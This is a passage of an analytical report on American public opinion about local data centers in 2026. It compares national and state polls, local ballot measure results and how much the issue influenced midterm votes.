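| AP-NORC | July 6–24 | Adults | Limiting the number of new data centers | Not found | About 6 in 10 for limits | Most Democrats and most Republicans for limits |
| YouGov | August 28–31 | General public | Construction "in their community" | Not found | Nearly two-thirds opposed | Not found |
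| CNBC | October | Voters | Within 10 miles of home | 24% on neither side | 63% opposed, 13% in favor | Opposed: Democrats 80%, MAGA supporters 40% |
| POLITICO | October | General public | Within three miles of home | Not found | 50% opposed | Not found for October |
| Voter Poll | October 22–November 3 | Midterm voters | "having one built in their community" | Not found | 76% opposed | Opposed: Democrats 87%, independents 78%, Republicans 62% |
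| Rasmussen Reports | November 15–17 | Likely voters | "a proposal to build a data center in their community" | 8% on neither side | 57% opposed, 35% in favor | For subscribers only |

Only Gallup's row quotes the survey question, while the other rows use pollsters' or reporters' descriptions of theirs. Annenberg's survey is less independent of the Voter Poll than the others are, because SSRS did the interviews for both, though with a different question and sample.

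### How a neutral option changes the Republican result

If a survey's only choices are support and opposition, people without a firm view have to pick one or say they don't know. Many of them will choose "neither support nor oppose" if it is offered, which lowers both support and opposition. Opposition can then drop below half while remaining the most common answer, even if nobody's view of data centers has changed. This could apply to many people, since CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* found that few said they knew a lot about the subject.

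In Gallup's March survey, which had no neutral option, 71 percent of respondents opposed local data centers and 27 percent favored them. In Annenberg's February–March survey, which had one, 49 percent were opposed, 21 percent were in favor and 30 percent took neither side. Opposition was 22 points higher without the neutral option, while support was only six points higher. This suggests that most people who take neither side lean toward opposing data centers, although Gallup's question also mentioned AI and the two samples were different.

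CNBC's survey is the clearest example of how a neutral option may hide majority opposition among Republicans. Among MAGA supporters, 40 percent opposed a data center within 10 miles, 29 percent supported one and 31 percent took neither side. If CNBC had made everyone choose, opposition from only about a third of that 31 percent would have produced a majority against. If the 31 percent had split in the same proportions as the others, 58 percent of MAGA supporters would have been opposed. A neutral option could hardly have hidden a majority among Democrats, since 80 percent were opposed and 4 percent were in favor.

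Political Wire gives support among all Republicans and Republican leaners, 24 percent, but not opposition. The rest of the survey allows an estimate. Suppose that CNBC's voters had the same party mix as ABC News' table with leaners included: 48 percent Democratic, 44 percent Republican and 8 percent independent. Suppose also that independents were as opposed as voters overall. Then:

63 = (0.48 × 80) + (0.44 × Republican opposition) + (0.08 × 63)

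In CNBC's survey, Republican opposition comes to about 45 percent, and it stays between 42 and 47 percent if the figure for independents is anywhere from 50 to 75 percent. That is a plurality, but well below the 62 to 66 percent estimated for Republicans and leaners in the Voter Poll. Among Republicans in CNBC's survey who took a side, however, about 65 percent were opposed, so the two surveys are consistent if the Voter Poll did not offer a neutral answer.

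Annenberg offered a neutral option, and 54 percent of Republicans still opposed new data centers in their area. The margin of error was 3.5 points for the whole sample, but it would be about six for Republicans if they made up a third of the sample, so the true figure could have been just under half. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey where many people took neither side, 57 percent were opposed overall, including about two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*.

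*Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, found that 46 percent of the public opposed local data centers and 26 percent favored them in August. Public First, which had also run POLITICO's July survey, conducted the poll. Although opposition fell short of a majority, data centers had the least support of the 10 kinds of local development tested.

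### How distance changes the result

Two New Jersey surveys each asked their respondents about data centers in more than one place. Lundry reports the figures from Stockton University's October survey of voters, and the New Jersey Globe (2026) also reported the result for respondents' own communities. For the other survey, *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (2026), the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll interviewed 1,004 adults from September 24 to 27.

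| Where the data center would be | Opposed, Stockton | Opposed, Rutgers-Eagleton | Strongly opposed, Rutgers-Eagleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States generally | 40% (and 40% in favor) | Not asked | Not asked |
| In New Jersey | 52% | 62% | 39% |
| In a neighboring county | Not asked | 64% | 42% |
| In their own town | 65% | 72% | 54% |

The surveys found different levels of opposition but similar effects of distance. Opposition was higher when the project was in the respondent's own town rather than somewhere in the state, by 13 points in Stockton's survey and 10 in Rutgers-Eagleton's. In the Rutgers-Eagleton survey, a project in a neighboring county was only slightly less acceptable than one somewhere in the state, and most of the increase came when the project moved to the respondent's own town. People therefore seem to care less about how many miles away a project is than about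 whether it would be in their town.

Strong opposition rose even more, from 39 to 54 percent, as some people who had been mildly opposed became strongly opposed. Republicans were still much more likely to support a project in their own town (34 percent) than independents (19 percent) or Democrats (14 percent).

The effect of distance is much harder to see when comparing different surveys. Opposition was 50 percent on POLITICO's three-mile question in October, but 63 percent on CNBC's 10-mile question. Other differences in the questions or samples must have outweighed distance.

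Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers*, an earlier survey of 642 people, measured support for banning data centers, which is not quite the same as opposing one. Fifty-six percent would have supported a ban in their own town, and 22 percent would have opposed it.

### Who changed their minds during the year

POLITICO repeated the same polling question during the year, and opposition to a data center within three miles rose from 28 percent in January to 41 percent in July and 50 percent in October. *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026), on the site Electoral-vote.com, also reports that support fell from 37 percent in January to 24 percent in July. In January, more people supported a nearby data center than opposed one. By July, opposition had gained the same 13 points that support had lost, and the share on neither side was still 35 percent.

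Opposition rose most among Democratic voters. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026), it rose from 33 to 53 percent between January and July among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and from 26 to 33 percent among Trump voters. The gap grew from seven points to 20, which is the polarization that Long and Blaeser described. POLITICO's October article gives no such breakdown, so it is unclear which voters account for the nine-point increase after July.

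Annenberg found that opposition to data center construction rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July, while support fell from 21 to 14 percent. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) reports that opposition rose sharply among both Democrats and Republicans, but does not report which group's opposition rose more.

Growing pessimism about AI doesn't seem to have caused the increase in opposition to data centers. In Annenberg's spring survey, 42 percent of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade. In the summer, 39 percent did, a difference within sampling error.

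Opposition rose more slowly in two other survey series. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) cites an Economist/YouGov result of 60 percent opposed by mid-June, compared with nearly two-thirds in late August. In Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers*, 52 percent were opposed and 39 percent in favor in June, and opposition was five points higher in November. The margin of error on that change is about four points, so Rasmussen's evidence of an increase is fairly weak by itself.

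### Why Democrats were more opposed

Different experience with AI probably doesn't explain the party differences. In the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll, 36 percent of Democrats, 37 percent of independents and 34 percent of Republicans deliberately used AI tools at least once a day. Annenberg also found that 60 percent of heavy AI users opposed a local data center, about the same as the 64 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month.

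Concern about the environment probably explains some of the party gap. AP-NORC found that about two-thirds of Democrats, half of independents and 4 in 10 Republicans were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact. In Gallup's survey, 78 percent of people who worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52 percent of those who did not. If both results applied to the same people, the difference in environmental concern would produce a party gap of about seven points. This estimate is rough because the two surveys defined concern differently, but it is far smaller than the 25-point gap in the Voter Poll.

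Even among people who weren't worried about the environment, a slight majority opposed a data center in their area.

### Age, education and region

Gallup found no meaningful differences in total opposition by age, race, education, income or type of community. This is hard to reconcile with the large education gap in Emerson's July poll. Emerson offered a neutral answer, which could explain part of the discrepancy if people with less education were more likely to choose it. Unlike Gallup, Annenberg found a difference by age, with 70 percent of adults under 30 opposed, compared with 57 percent of those 65 and older.

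Gallup found more opposition in the South (75 percent) and Midwest (76 percent) than in the East (68 percent) and West (63 percent). Democrats were more opposed than Republicans nationally, even though the South and Midwest are less Democratic than the East and West. Something other than party must also have mattered, perhaps the number of projects proposed nearby.

### What people thought of candidates

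POLITICO also asked in October how a candidate's position on a nearby data center would affect respondents' support. Forty-seven percent said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed one, and 36 percent said the same of a Republican. The gap was smaller for candidates who favored one, with 41 percent less likely to support such a Republican and 39 percent less likely to support such a Democrat.

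A Republican candidate could therefore avoid most of the damage by opposing a project but would get less credit for it than a Democrat. The parties' reputations may partly explain this. Nearly half of respondents named Republicans as the party most eager to build data centers, up from 38 percent in January, while 44 percent named Democrats as the party that would stop local development. Forty-six percent did not know where their own House candidate stood.

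These answers don't measure how many votes changed. People may say "more likely" simply because they like the position, and a TrueDot experiment that Lundry describes found that direct questions can make data centers seem more influential. The same caution applies to POLITICO's July survey, in which nearly half of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who proposed a statewide moratorium (Wiederkehr, 2026, *July 2026 POLITICO Poll results on data centers, taxes and candidate scandals*).

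### Which parts of the 76 percent result hold up

The most consistent finding is that Democrats were more opposed than Republicans, whether or not the question offered a neutral option, and at every distance for which pollsters published a party split. The size of the gap is much less certain. It was 15 points in Annenberg's survey, 25 in the Voter Poll and probably about 35 in CNBC's. Independents fell between the two parties in the Voter Poll but were level with Republicans in Annenberg's survey.

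The evidence that more people oppose local data centers than support them is nearly as strong. POLITICO's January survey was the only one in which supporters outnumbered opponents, and by July, POLITICO also found more opponents than supporters.

The 76 percent figure itself depends much more on the survey. A neutral option can explain why POLITICO, CNBC and Annenberg found less opposition, but it can't explain Rasmussen's result, because only 8 percent of Rasmussen's respondents took neither side. Oversampling Republicans can't explain it either. Even if all of Rasmussen's respondents had been Republicans and had answered as Republicans did in the Voter Poll, 62 percent would have been opposed, still more than the 57 percent Rasmussen found. The description of a "proposal" may have made people more receptive, or the two firms may have reached different kinds of voters within each party.

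Interviewing only people who voted may have raised the Voter Poll's total, since people who follow politics less closely are probably less likely both to vote and to have a firm opinion. But the effect was probably small, because Gallup interviewed the general public, also without a neutral option, and its March figure was only five points lower. That gap includes both the increase in opposition between March and November and any difference between voters and everyone else.

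That most Republicans opposed local data centers is the least certain of the main findings. Gallup, Change Research's April survey and, narrowly, Annenberg support it. However, the estimate of Republican opposition for CNBC's survey is below half, and only 33 percent of Trump voters were opposed in POLITICO's July survey. In Rasmussen's November survey, more Republicans may have been in favor than opposed. If they were 14 points less opposed than the whole sample, as in the Voter Poll, 43 percent would have been opposed and, with 8 percent undecided, 49 percent in favor.

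## What local ballot measures show about opposition across party lines

On November 3, voters in 10 states also decided local measures about data centers. By Lundry's count, the side in favor of banning, pausing, limiting or rejecting data centers won 46 of 47. Its median share of the vote was about 77 percent, and it won 73 percent of the roughly 260,000 votes cast across all the measures.

The local ballot measures are a good check on whether people meant what they told pollsters, because some of the votes could stop a project. But ballots are secret, so the results don't show how Republicans voted. The only way to estimate that is to look at places with so many Republicans that the side favoring restrictions could not have won by as much without their votes.

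Lundry's figures come from Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which classifies each yes or no vote as "Restrict" or "Allow". For example, a no vote on whether a council should approve data centers counts as "Restrict". A yes vote favored data centers in 13 of the measures, and all 13 failed. A yes vote meant restriction in the other 34, and 33 passed. Voters were therefore not just approving or rejecting whatever was on the ballot.

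### Why the counts differ

Other counts differ slightly. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) cites a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, in which the restricting side won 40 of 41 measures. Neither source explains the difference of six measures, but comparing their categories suggests that four of the six were moratoriums in Maine.

| Type of measure | Number, Lundry | Number, Bonatesta | Restricting side's average share, Lundry |
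|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes | 10 | 9 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project or site | 6 | 6 | 79% |
| Full or partial bans | 18 | 17 | 78% for bans on any size, 71% for bans above a certain size |
| Moratoriums | 7 | 3 | 74% |
| Procedural rules | 5 | 5 | 51% |
| Financial guarantee | 1 | 1 | 87% |
| Total | 47 | 41 | |

The match is approximate, because the two sources don't define every category in the same way.

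On the afternoon of November 4, the libertarian magazine Reason reported that the side favoring restrictions had won "all but two" of 41 measures. It did not name the two, and some results were probably still incomplete. A day later, Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reported that that side had lost only one of the 41.

Two other totals, both from Redbud Consulting's tracker, also reflect incomplete results. On November 7, *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave a total of 45 measures. *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (VW Independent, 2026) had the side favoring restrictions ahead 44 to 1, with two contests still uncounted.

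All of these totals count some disputes more than once. Wilmington, Ohio, had four measures, so one voter there could cast four of the 260,000 votes. Ohio's 21 measures were in 18 communities, and the side favoring restrictions won in all 18. In Piqua, voters banned data centers by about two to one and also recalled three city commissioners who had approved a data center for Meta.

### Four places

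Exact 2024 presidential results for the four places below have not turned up, so the table gives the winner in each county.

| Place | What voters decided | Restricting side's share | 2024 presidential winner in the county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Ohio | Four rezonings for data centers | About 80% on each | Trump (Clinton County) |
| Morgan County, Illinois | Whether to restrict data centers (advisory) | 88% | Trump |
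| Alhambra, California | Whether to lock in a ban | 83%, with ballots still being counted | Harris (Los Angeles County) |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Review rules for large industrial projects | About 24% | Trump (Cass County) |

Wilmington's city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. Residents petitioned to overturn the decision and filed 1,529 signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. They needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35 percent of turnout in the last election for governor, so the petition had nearly half as many signatures as that election had voters.

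The developer's deal for the site reportedly fell through over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings. The result is fairly direct evidence of local opposition, although some voters may have objected to any industrial use of the land. The Ohio Supreme Court blocked a separate measure to restrict data centers in the city before it reached voters (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*).

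In Morgan County, restrictions on data centers won 88 percent of the vote, on more than 10,000 ballots. The question was nonbinding (Capitol City Now, *Morgan County voters to weigh in on data center restrictions*, 2026). The wording its sponsors proposed asked whether there should be restrictions on building data centers in the county (WLDS, *Nov Ref on Data Centers?*, 2026). Someone who would welcome a data center with a noise limit could vote yes, so the share who opposed any data center was probably below 88 percent.

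Alhambra, a city of about 80,000 people outside Los Angeles, voted on a much stricter measure, which would lock in the city's existing ban on data centers. Of the votes counted by November 8, 83 percent were in favor.

Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 people near Fargo, was the only place where the restricting side lost. The measure lost 325 to 105, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. It would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve future industrial projects of any kind above a certain size. Applied Digital was already building a data center in Harwood, and the measure would not have affected it, so residents were not deciding whether to have one.

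Mayor Blake Hankey argued that these requirements would be a financial burden on such a small city. He and the regional chamber of commerce opposed the measure, and the chamber helped pay for mailers against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Michael Swartz, one of the measure's sponsors, also blamed a rewritten ballot summary that made the rules sound more burdensome. Some of the 325 may have welcomed data centers and others may simply have disliked the cost of the rules, but the result doesn't show how many were in each group.

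### How many Republicans must have voted to restrict

A lopsided result in a Republican area sets a minimum for Republican support, just as the Voter Poll's national total set a minimum for women and other large groups. If Republicans are a share p of voters and the restricting side wins a share s, then:

minimum share of Republicans who voted to restrict = (s − (1 − p)) ÷ p

For example, if Republicans were 65 percent of voters and the restricting side won 88 percent of the vote, everyone else could supply at most 35 points. The other 53 points would have to come from Republicans, so at least about 82 percent of them would have voted for that side. The table gives this minimum for three of the places at different values of p.

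| Place | If Republicans were 30% of voters | 40% | 50% | 65% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington (80% to restrict) | 33% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Alhambra (83%) | 43% | 58% | 66% | 74% | 77% |
| Morgan County (88%) | 60% | 70% | 76% | 82% | 84% |

Morgan County is the best place to try this with real results. Trump won more than half the vote there in 2024, so 50 percent is a deliberately low estimate of the share of voters who had backed him. On that assumption, at least 76 percent of Trump voters must have voted to restrict data centers. The true figure was probably higher, since the minimum assumes that everyone who had not backed Trump voted for restrictions.

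The calculation treats Trump voters as Republicans, although some of them would call themselves independents. It also assumes that the 2026 electorate had the same political makeup as the 2024 electorate. Republican turnout may have fallen, but only a very large drop would change the conclusion, because a majority of Trump voters must have voted to restrict as long as they made up more than 24 percent of the people who answered the question.

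Skipped questions matter a bit more. Local questions usually come near the end of a ballot, and some voters don't get that far. Suppose half of all voters had backed Trump, and 10 percent of all voters, all of them Trump voters, had skipped the question. At least 73 percent of the Trump voters who answered, or 58 percent of all Trump voters who turned out, would still have voted to restrict.

Wilmington's result is weaker evidence because the margin was smaller and the city may be less Republican than the county around it. But if Republicans were more than 40 percent of voters on the rezonings, most of them must have voted to overturn them. In Alhambra, Republicans would have to have been more than 34 percent of voters to be sure that most of them voted with the majority, which is doubtful in a Democratic part of California. If they were only a quarter of voters, at least 32 percent of them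 must have voted with the majority, but the result doesn't show what most of them wanted.

The minimum of 76 percent in Morgan County is higher than the 62 percent of Republicans who opposed a local data center in the Voter Poll. The poll could still be accurate, because supporting restrictions is easier than opposing a data center outright.

Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in places that passed restrictions, "at least in their votes", according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Vote totals alone can't establish that. If half of Morgan County's voters had backed Trump, the result would be the same whether Trump voters and everyone else had voted alike or everyone else was 24 points more likely to want restrictions. Nationally, the gap between Republicans and everyone else in the Voter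 Poll was about 20 points, so a party difference of that size could exist in Morgan County without showing up in the result.

### Ballot wording and the type of measure

The restricting side averaged 76 percent in the 38 measures whose ballot language included the words "data center" and 64 percent in the nine without them. Lundry concludes that using the words mattered, but the type of measure is probably a better explanation. Five of the nine were procedural rules, such as a public vote on large developments, and the restricting side averaged only 51 percent on those. For all nine to average 64 percent, the other four must have averaged about 80:

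((9 × 64) − (5 × 51)) ÷ 4 = 80.25

Excluding the procedural rules, the side seeking to restrict data centers did slightly better on measures that didn't use the words "data center" than on those that did. The four measures without those words were probably Wilmington's rezonings. After months of argument, voters there would have known what the land was for.

Harwood partly explains the low average for procedural rules, but without it the average is still only 57 percent. Grove City, Ohio, passed a requirement for public votes on large developments with 55 percent. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, zoning was the only way for the township to get a say over a data center planned at an old power plant, and it passed with just 53 percent. A procedural measure did somewhat better earlier in the year in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66 percent of voters chose to require public approval for large tax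 incremental districts, which use future property taxes to pay for development.

Rules like these can also delay a factory or a housing project, so even people who dislike data centers have a reason to vote against the rules. Direct questions about data centers produced much larger margins. In an advisory vote in Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 percent said the city council should not approve data centers for AI. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that at least 74 percent voted against data centers in each of four townships in Madison County, Illinois.

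Bans on data centers above a certain size fell in between, at 71 percent on average. Trenton, Ohio, voted 80 percent to 20 to limit new data centers to 25 megawatts (Knobel 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*). Such a limit still allows small data centers, so people who voted for it don't necessarily oppose all data centers.

Five procedural measures are not many, and different communities voted on different types. Part of the gap could reflect differences between the places themselves.

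### Why these places don't represent the country

Measures usually reach the ballot in places with an existing dispute. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, Smartland Energy proposed a gas power plant in June to supply a future data center next door. Opponents began a petition, and in November nearly 77 percent of voters banned data centers in the city. Angela Huffman, an organizer, told The VW Independent that residents already knew about the issue and that the main challenge was finding them in time to sign. Morgan County's question also came from two local groups worried about a project on the county line.

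Local ballot measures on data centers tend to come from places with unusually strong and well-organized opposition, so their average result probably overstates the opposition that a vote in every American community would find. Towns that have no proposed data center, or that welcome one, have little reason to hold a vote. Weak opposition can also fail to get a measure onto the ballot. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of a project collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, according to Ballotpedia.

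Some places with strong opposition are also missing from the ballot results. The city council in Mason, Michigan, repealed a disputed data center ordinance instead of sending it to voters. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center.

About three-quarters of the measures were in Ohio, Illinois and Maine. Texas and Virginia, where companies have built many data centers, had none.

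Still, voters decided these measures on the day of a national election, so turnout was not limited to people who cared about data centers. Opposition in Ohio also extended beyond the 18 communities with measures. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, cited by Trapnell, 71 percent of respondents statewide favored a temporary ban on building new data centers.

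## Whether opposition to data centers changed votes

Someone can vote against a data center on a local ballot measure and still choose candidates for other reasons. In the Voter Poll, most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted for a Republican. An issue's salience is how much it matters to a person's vote. Measures of data centers' salience in 2026 ranged from 1 to 57 percent of voters, depending on how pollsters asked.

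### How much voters said the issue mattered

In NBC's version of the Voter Poll, which Lundry quotes, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial (23 percent) or major (33 percent) factor when they chose a candidate for Congress. More voters said the same of government corruption (90 percent), the cost of living (89 percent), the war in Iran (74 percent) and immigration enforcement (73 percent).

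Those five figures add up to 382 percent, so the average voter called almost four of the five issues crucial or major. Voters could rate as many issues highly as they liked, so a majority for any one issue means less than it seems to.

When pollsters made people pick a single issue, hardly anyone picked data centers.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voter Poll, NBC version | How much AI and data centers mattered to the vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
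| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Whether those positions influenced the vote at all, and then how much | 33% influenced |
| TrueDot | Most important issue in the vote | 3% data centers |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
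| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1% AI |

The high and low figures are compatible because a voter can call data centers a major factor and still name grocery prices as the top issue. In TrueDot's survey, data centers ranked 14th of 15 issues, and 10 percent of respondents wanted the federal government to make them a priority in 2027, compared with 38 percent for the economy.

Cygnal is a Republican polling firm, and its 1 percent figure is for AI in general. A voter angry about a nearby data center might not have thought of the issue as "AI". Brent Buchanan, the firm's founder, said at the event Mills describes that the same respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. In August, Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?* (2026) had listed data centers among the forces shaping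 the midterm electorate.

Reason, which reported NBC's October figure of 3 percent, argued that this was a lot for an issue nobody would have named in 2024. It also pointed out that worries about data centers are largely worries about electricity prices, so some people who chose the cost of living may have had data centers in mind. This is plausible, since 76 percent of Texas voters in a University of Houston poll cited by Lundry expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. But people who named the cost of living were also thinking about groceries, housing and gas, and no poll measures how much of their anger was about data centers.

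In the Voter Poll, 76 percent of voters opposed a local data center and 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. At least 32 percent must therefore have done both (76 + 56 − 100), and at least 20 percent were opposed without considering the subject that important (76 − 56). The published results don't show the actual size of either group.

### The TrueDot experiment

TrueDot tested how much the wording of the question affects the answer by randomly splitting its 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in the second half, 33 percent reported an influence.

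TrueDot assigned people to the halves at random, so the wording almost certainly caused the difference. With about 976 people in each half, the 24-point gap has a margin of error of about four points, or closer to six with a design effect like the one SSRS used in 2025.

OpenAI, which paid for the survey, needs data centers and would benefit if politicians believed opposing them wins few votes. A sponsor can choose which questions to ask and which results to release, but it would have trouble biasing a comparison between two randomly assigned halves of the sample. The 3 percent who named data centers as their top issue also matches NBC's October figure, although NBC asked about the top issue facing the country, not the top issue in deciding how to vote.

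The first version of the question seems to have encouraged people to say that data centers influenced their vote, since "how much" implies at least some influence. The second version may have led too few people to say so, because those influenced only slightly could answer "no", and some survey takers say no to avoid further questions. The true share is probably between 33 and 57 percent, if people can judge such influence at all.

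The Voter Poll's 56 percent came from a question more like TrueDot's first version. If the Voter Poll had asked a yes-or-no question first, and this had lowered the figure by the same proportion, the result would have been about 32 percent. This estimate is rough because the answer choices were different.

Even if voters accurately report whether data centers influenced their vote, their answers don't show how many votes changed. A lifelong Democrat who disliked data centers could truthfully say the issue influenced their vote "some" even if they were always certain to vote for a Democrat. TrueDot also found that 28 percent said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves. For some people, a data center may have been one example of a broader complaint about who makes decisions.

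### Which party voters preferred on the issue

Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground districts in a post-election survey by Hart Research, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Neither party had an edge in August. Voters also said, by 56 percent to 20 percent, that Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people.

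The survey's sponsor, Climate Power, had good reason to welcome that result. The group supports Democrats, and Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) describes the group's August memo advising the party's campaign committees and potential 2028 presidential candidates on how to use the issue. An advantage that appeared between August and November makes that advice look successful. Climate Power also used the new survey to argue that Congress should make technology companies power their data centers with new clean energy.

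The 21-point figure may still be right, but the public account of the survey comes from its sponsor, and NJTODAY.NEWS did not review it independently. Hart conducted an earlier survey for Climate Power and three other groups to learn what messages could help Democratic candidates win, according to *Building Energy Affordability into Campaigns’ Messaging* (Garin and Campbell, 2026). It covered 51 House districts, most of them competitive, where Democrats led by 49 percent to 43 percent in June.

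If the November survey covered similar districts, a 21-point lead is well above the Democrats' June lead there. It is also about twice their national lead in the House vote, which was roughly 10 points. Some people who voted Republican must therefore have preferred Democrats on data centers, or at least not preferred Republicans, which is evidence that the issue was not always decisive.

A pollster can get closer to measuring the effect on votes by asking people to choose between two hypothetical candidates who differ only on data centers. Napolitan News Service (2026) did this in a May survey of 1,000 registered voters. One candidate wanted to ban new data centers because of their energy and water use, and the other wanted to build them for the jobs and tax revenue. Voters were evenly divided, with 42 percent choosing the candidate who wanted to build.

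The result is probably out of date, because opposition rose during the summer. The survey was also unusually favorable to data centers. Its questionnaire described them as supporting high-speed internet, remote work and telehealth, without mentioning AI. After reading that description, 49 percent of respondents favored a data center in their community and 40 percent opposed one. Even so, the result suggests that a candidate's opposition to data centers sounds less attractive when the rival promises something in return.

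### What party alone would produce

CBS News reported that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, and described this as a benefit to Democratic candidates. Judging that claim requires knowing how opponents would have voted if the issue had made no difference. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers, so opponents as a group would vote Democratic even if the issue changed no votes.

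A simple benchmark assumes that within each party group, people who opposed a local data center voted Democratic at the same rate as everyone else in the group. In ABC News' table, 98 percent of Democrats, 56 percent of independents and 6 percent of Republicans voted for a Democratic House candidate. Multiplying each group's rate by its numbers of opponents and other voters gives the Democratic votes that would come from opponents and from everyone else. Except for the voting rates in the second column, every figure is a percentage of all voters.

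| Party | Voted Democratic | Opponents | Democratic votes from opponents | Everyone else | Democratic votes from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 98% | 29.6 | 29.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Independents | 56% | 25.7 | 14.4 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Republicans | 6% | 20.5 | 1.2 | 12.5 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 75.8 | 44.6 | 24.2 | 9.1 |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

If data centers had no effect on how people within each party group voted, Democrats would have won 59 percent of opponents' votes (44.6 divided by 75.8) and 38 percent of everyone else's (9.1 divided by 24.2), a gap of 21 points.

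CBS's statement that most opponents of data centers backed Democrats is what one would expect even if the issue changed no votes. The share of opponents who voted for each party in House races would be a better test, but no published figure has been found.

If someone does publish it, the vote of people who did not object will be more informative than the vote of those who did. Suppose that 60 percent of independents who opposed a data center voted Democratic, compared with only 42 percent of other independents. This large gap would keep the overall figure for independents at 56 percent. Because opponents were so numerous, the Democratic share among all opponents would rise only from 59 percent to 60, too little to notice after rounding and sampling error. Among everyone else, it would fall from 38 percent to 34.

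Opposition to data centers could also have changed few House votes among people who still called themselves Republicans. Only 6 percent of them voted for a House Democrat for any reason, so those who did so because of data centers were at most 2 percent of all voters. The issue could have changed many more votes among independents.

### Why a larger gap would not prove cause

One of several possible explanations for a gap of more than 21 points is that independents lean toward different parties. ABC's figures imply that about 95 percent of Democratic leaners voted for a Democrat, compared with about 6 percent of Republican leaners. If 85 percent of Democratic leaners and 70 percent of Republican leaners opposed a data center, 59 percent of independents who opposed one would have voted for a Democrat, compared with 44 percent of other independents, even if the issue changed no one's vote.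 The gap between all opponents and all other voters would grow from 21 points to about 26.

The same thing can happen within narrower groups. Republicans who opposed data centers may also have disliked Trump or worried more about the environment, and either could lead them to vote for a Democrat. An analyst with the full Voter Poll data could compare people with the same party, leaning, ideology and opinion of Trump, but could never be sure of having accounted for everything else that influenced their votes.

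Supporting a candidate can also lead voters to oppose data centers, because voters often adopt positions from candidates they already like. In POLITICO's surveys, opposition rose fastest among people who had voted for Harris. Some of them may have turned against data centers because Democrats were criticizing them.

The benchmark can also miss real effects. Someone who left the Republican Party over a data center and now identifies as an independent would look like any other independent in the Voter Poll. The poll also excludes people who didn't vote. If anger about a project led more Democrats to vote, the Democratic total would rise without any change in how each party group voted.

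Interviewing the same people early in the year and again after the election would avoid some of these problems, because it would show who switched candidates and what they had thought of data centers beforehand. No such survey has turned up.

### What happened in the main races

The other evidence comes from the campaigns. Many candidates who attacked data centers won, but most of them were Democrats in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic victory in any case. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the party's voters as united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. CBS News (2026) attributed Republican losses to the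 economy.

It is more useful to look at races in which Republicans made the attack.

| Race | Who attacked whom over data centers | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown (D) attacked Jon Husted (R) | Brown |
| South Carolina, Senate | Annie Andrews (D) attacked Darlene Graham (R) | Andrews |
| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa (D) attacked Greg Abbott (R) | Hinojosa |
| Wisconsin, governor | Tom Tiffany (R) attacked David Crowley (D) | Crowley |
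| Pennsylvania, governor | Stacy Garrity (R) attacked Josh Shapiro (D) | Shapiro |

Democrats won all five races, both where they attacked their opponents over data centers and where they were attacked themselves. That pattern fits a national swing to Democrats at least as well as it fits a penalty for candidates with ties to data centers. Five well-known races can't settle the question, though, and the two Democrats under attack, Shapiro and Crowley, did not defend data centers. Shapiro imposed new rules on data centers after Garrity's criticism, and a group supporting Crowley promised in its ads that he would stop data centers from raising energy bills.

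#### Ohio

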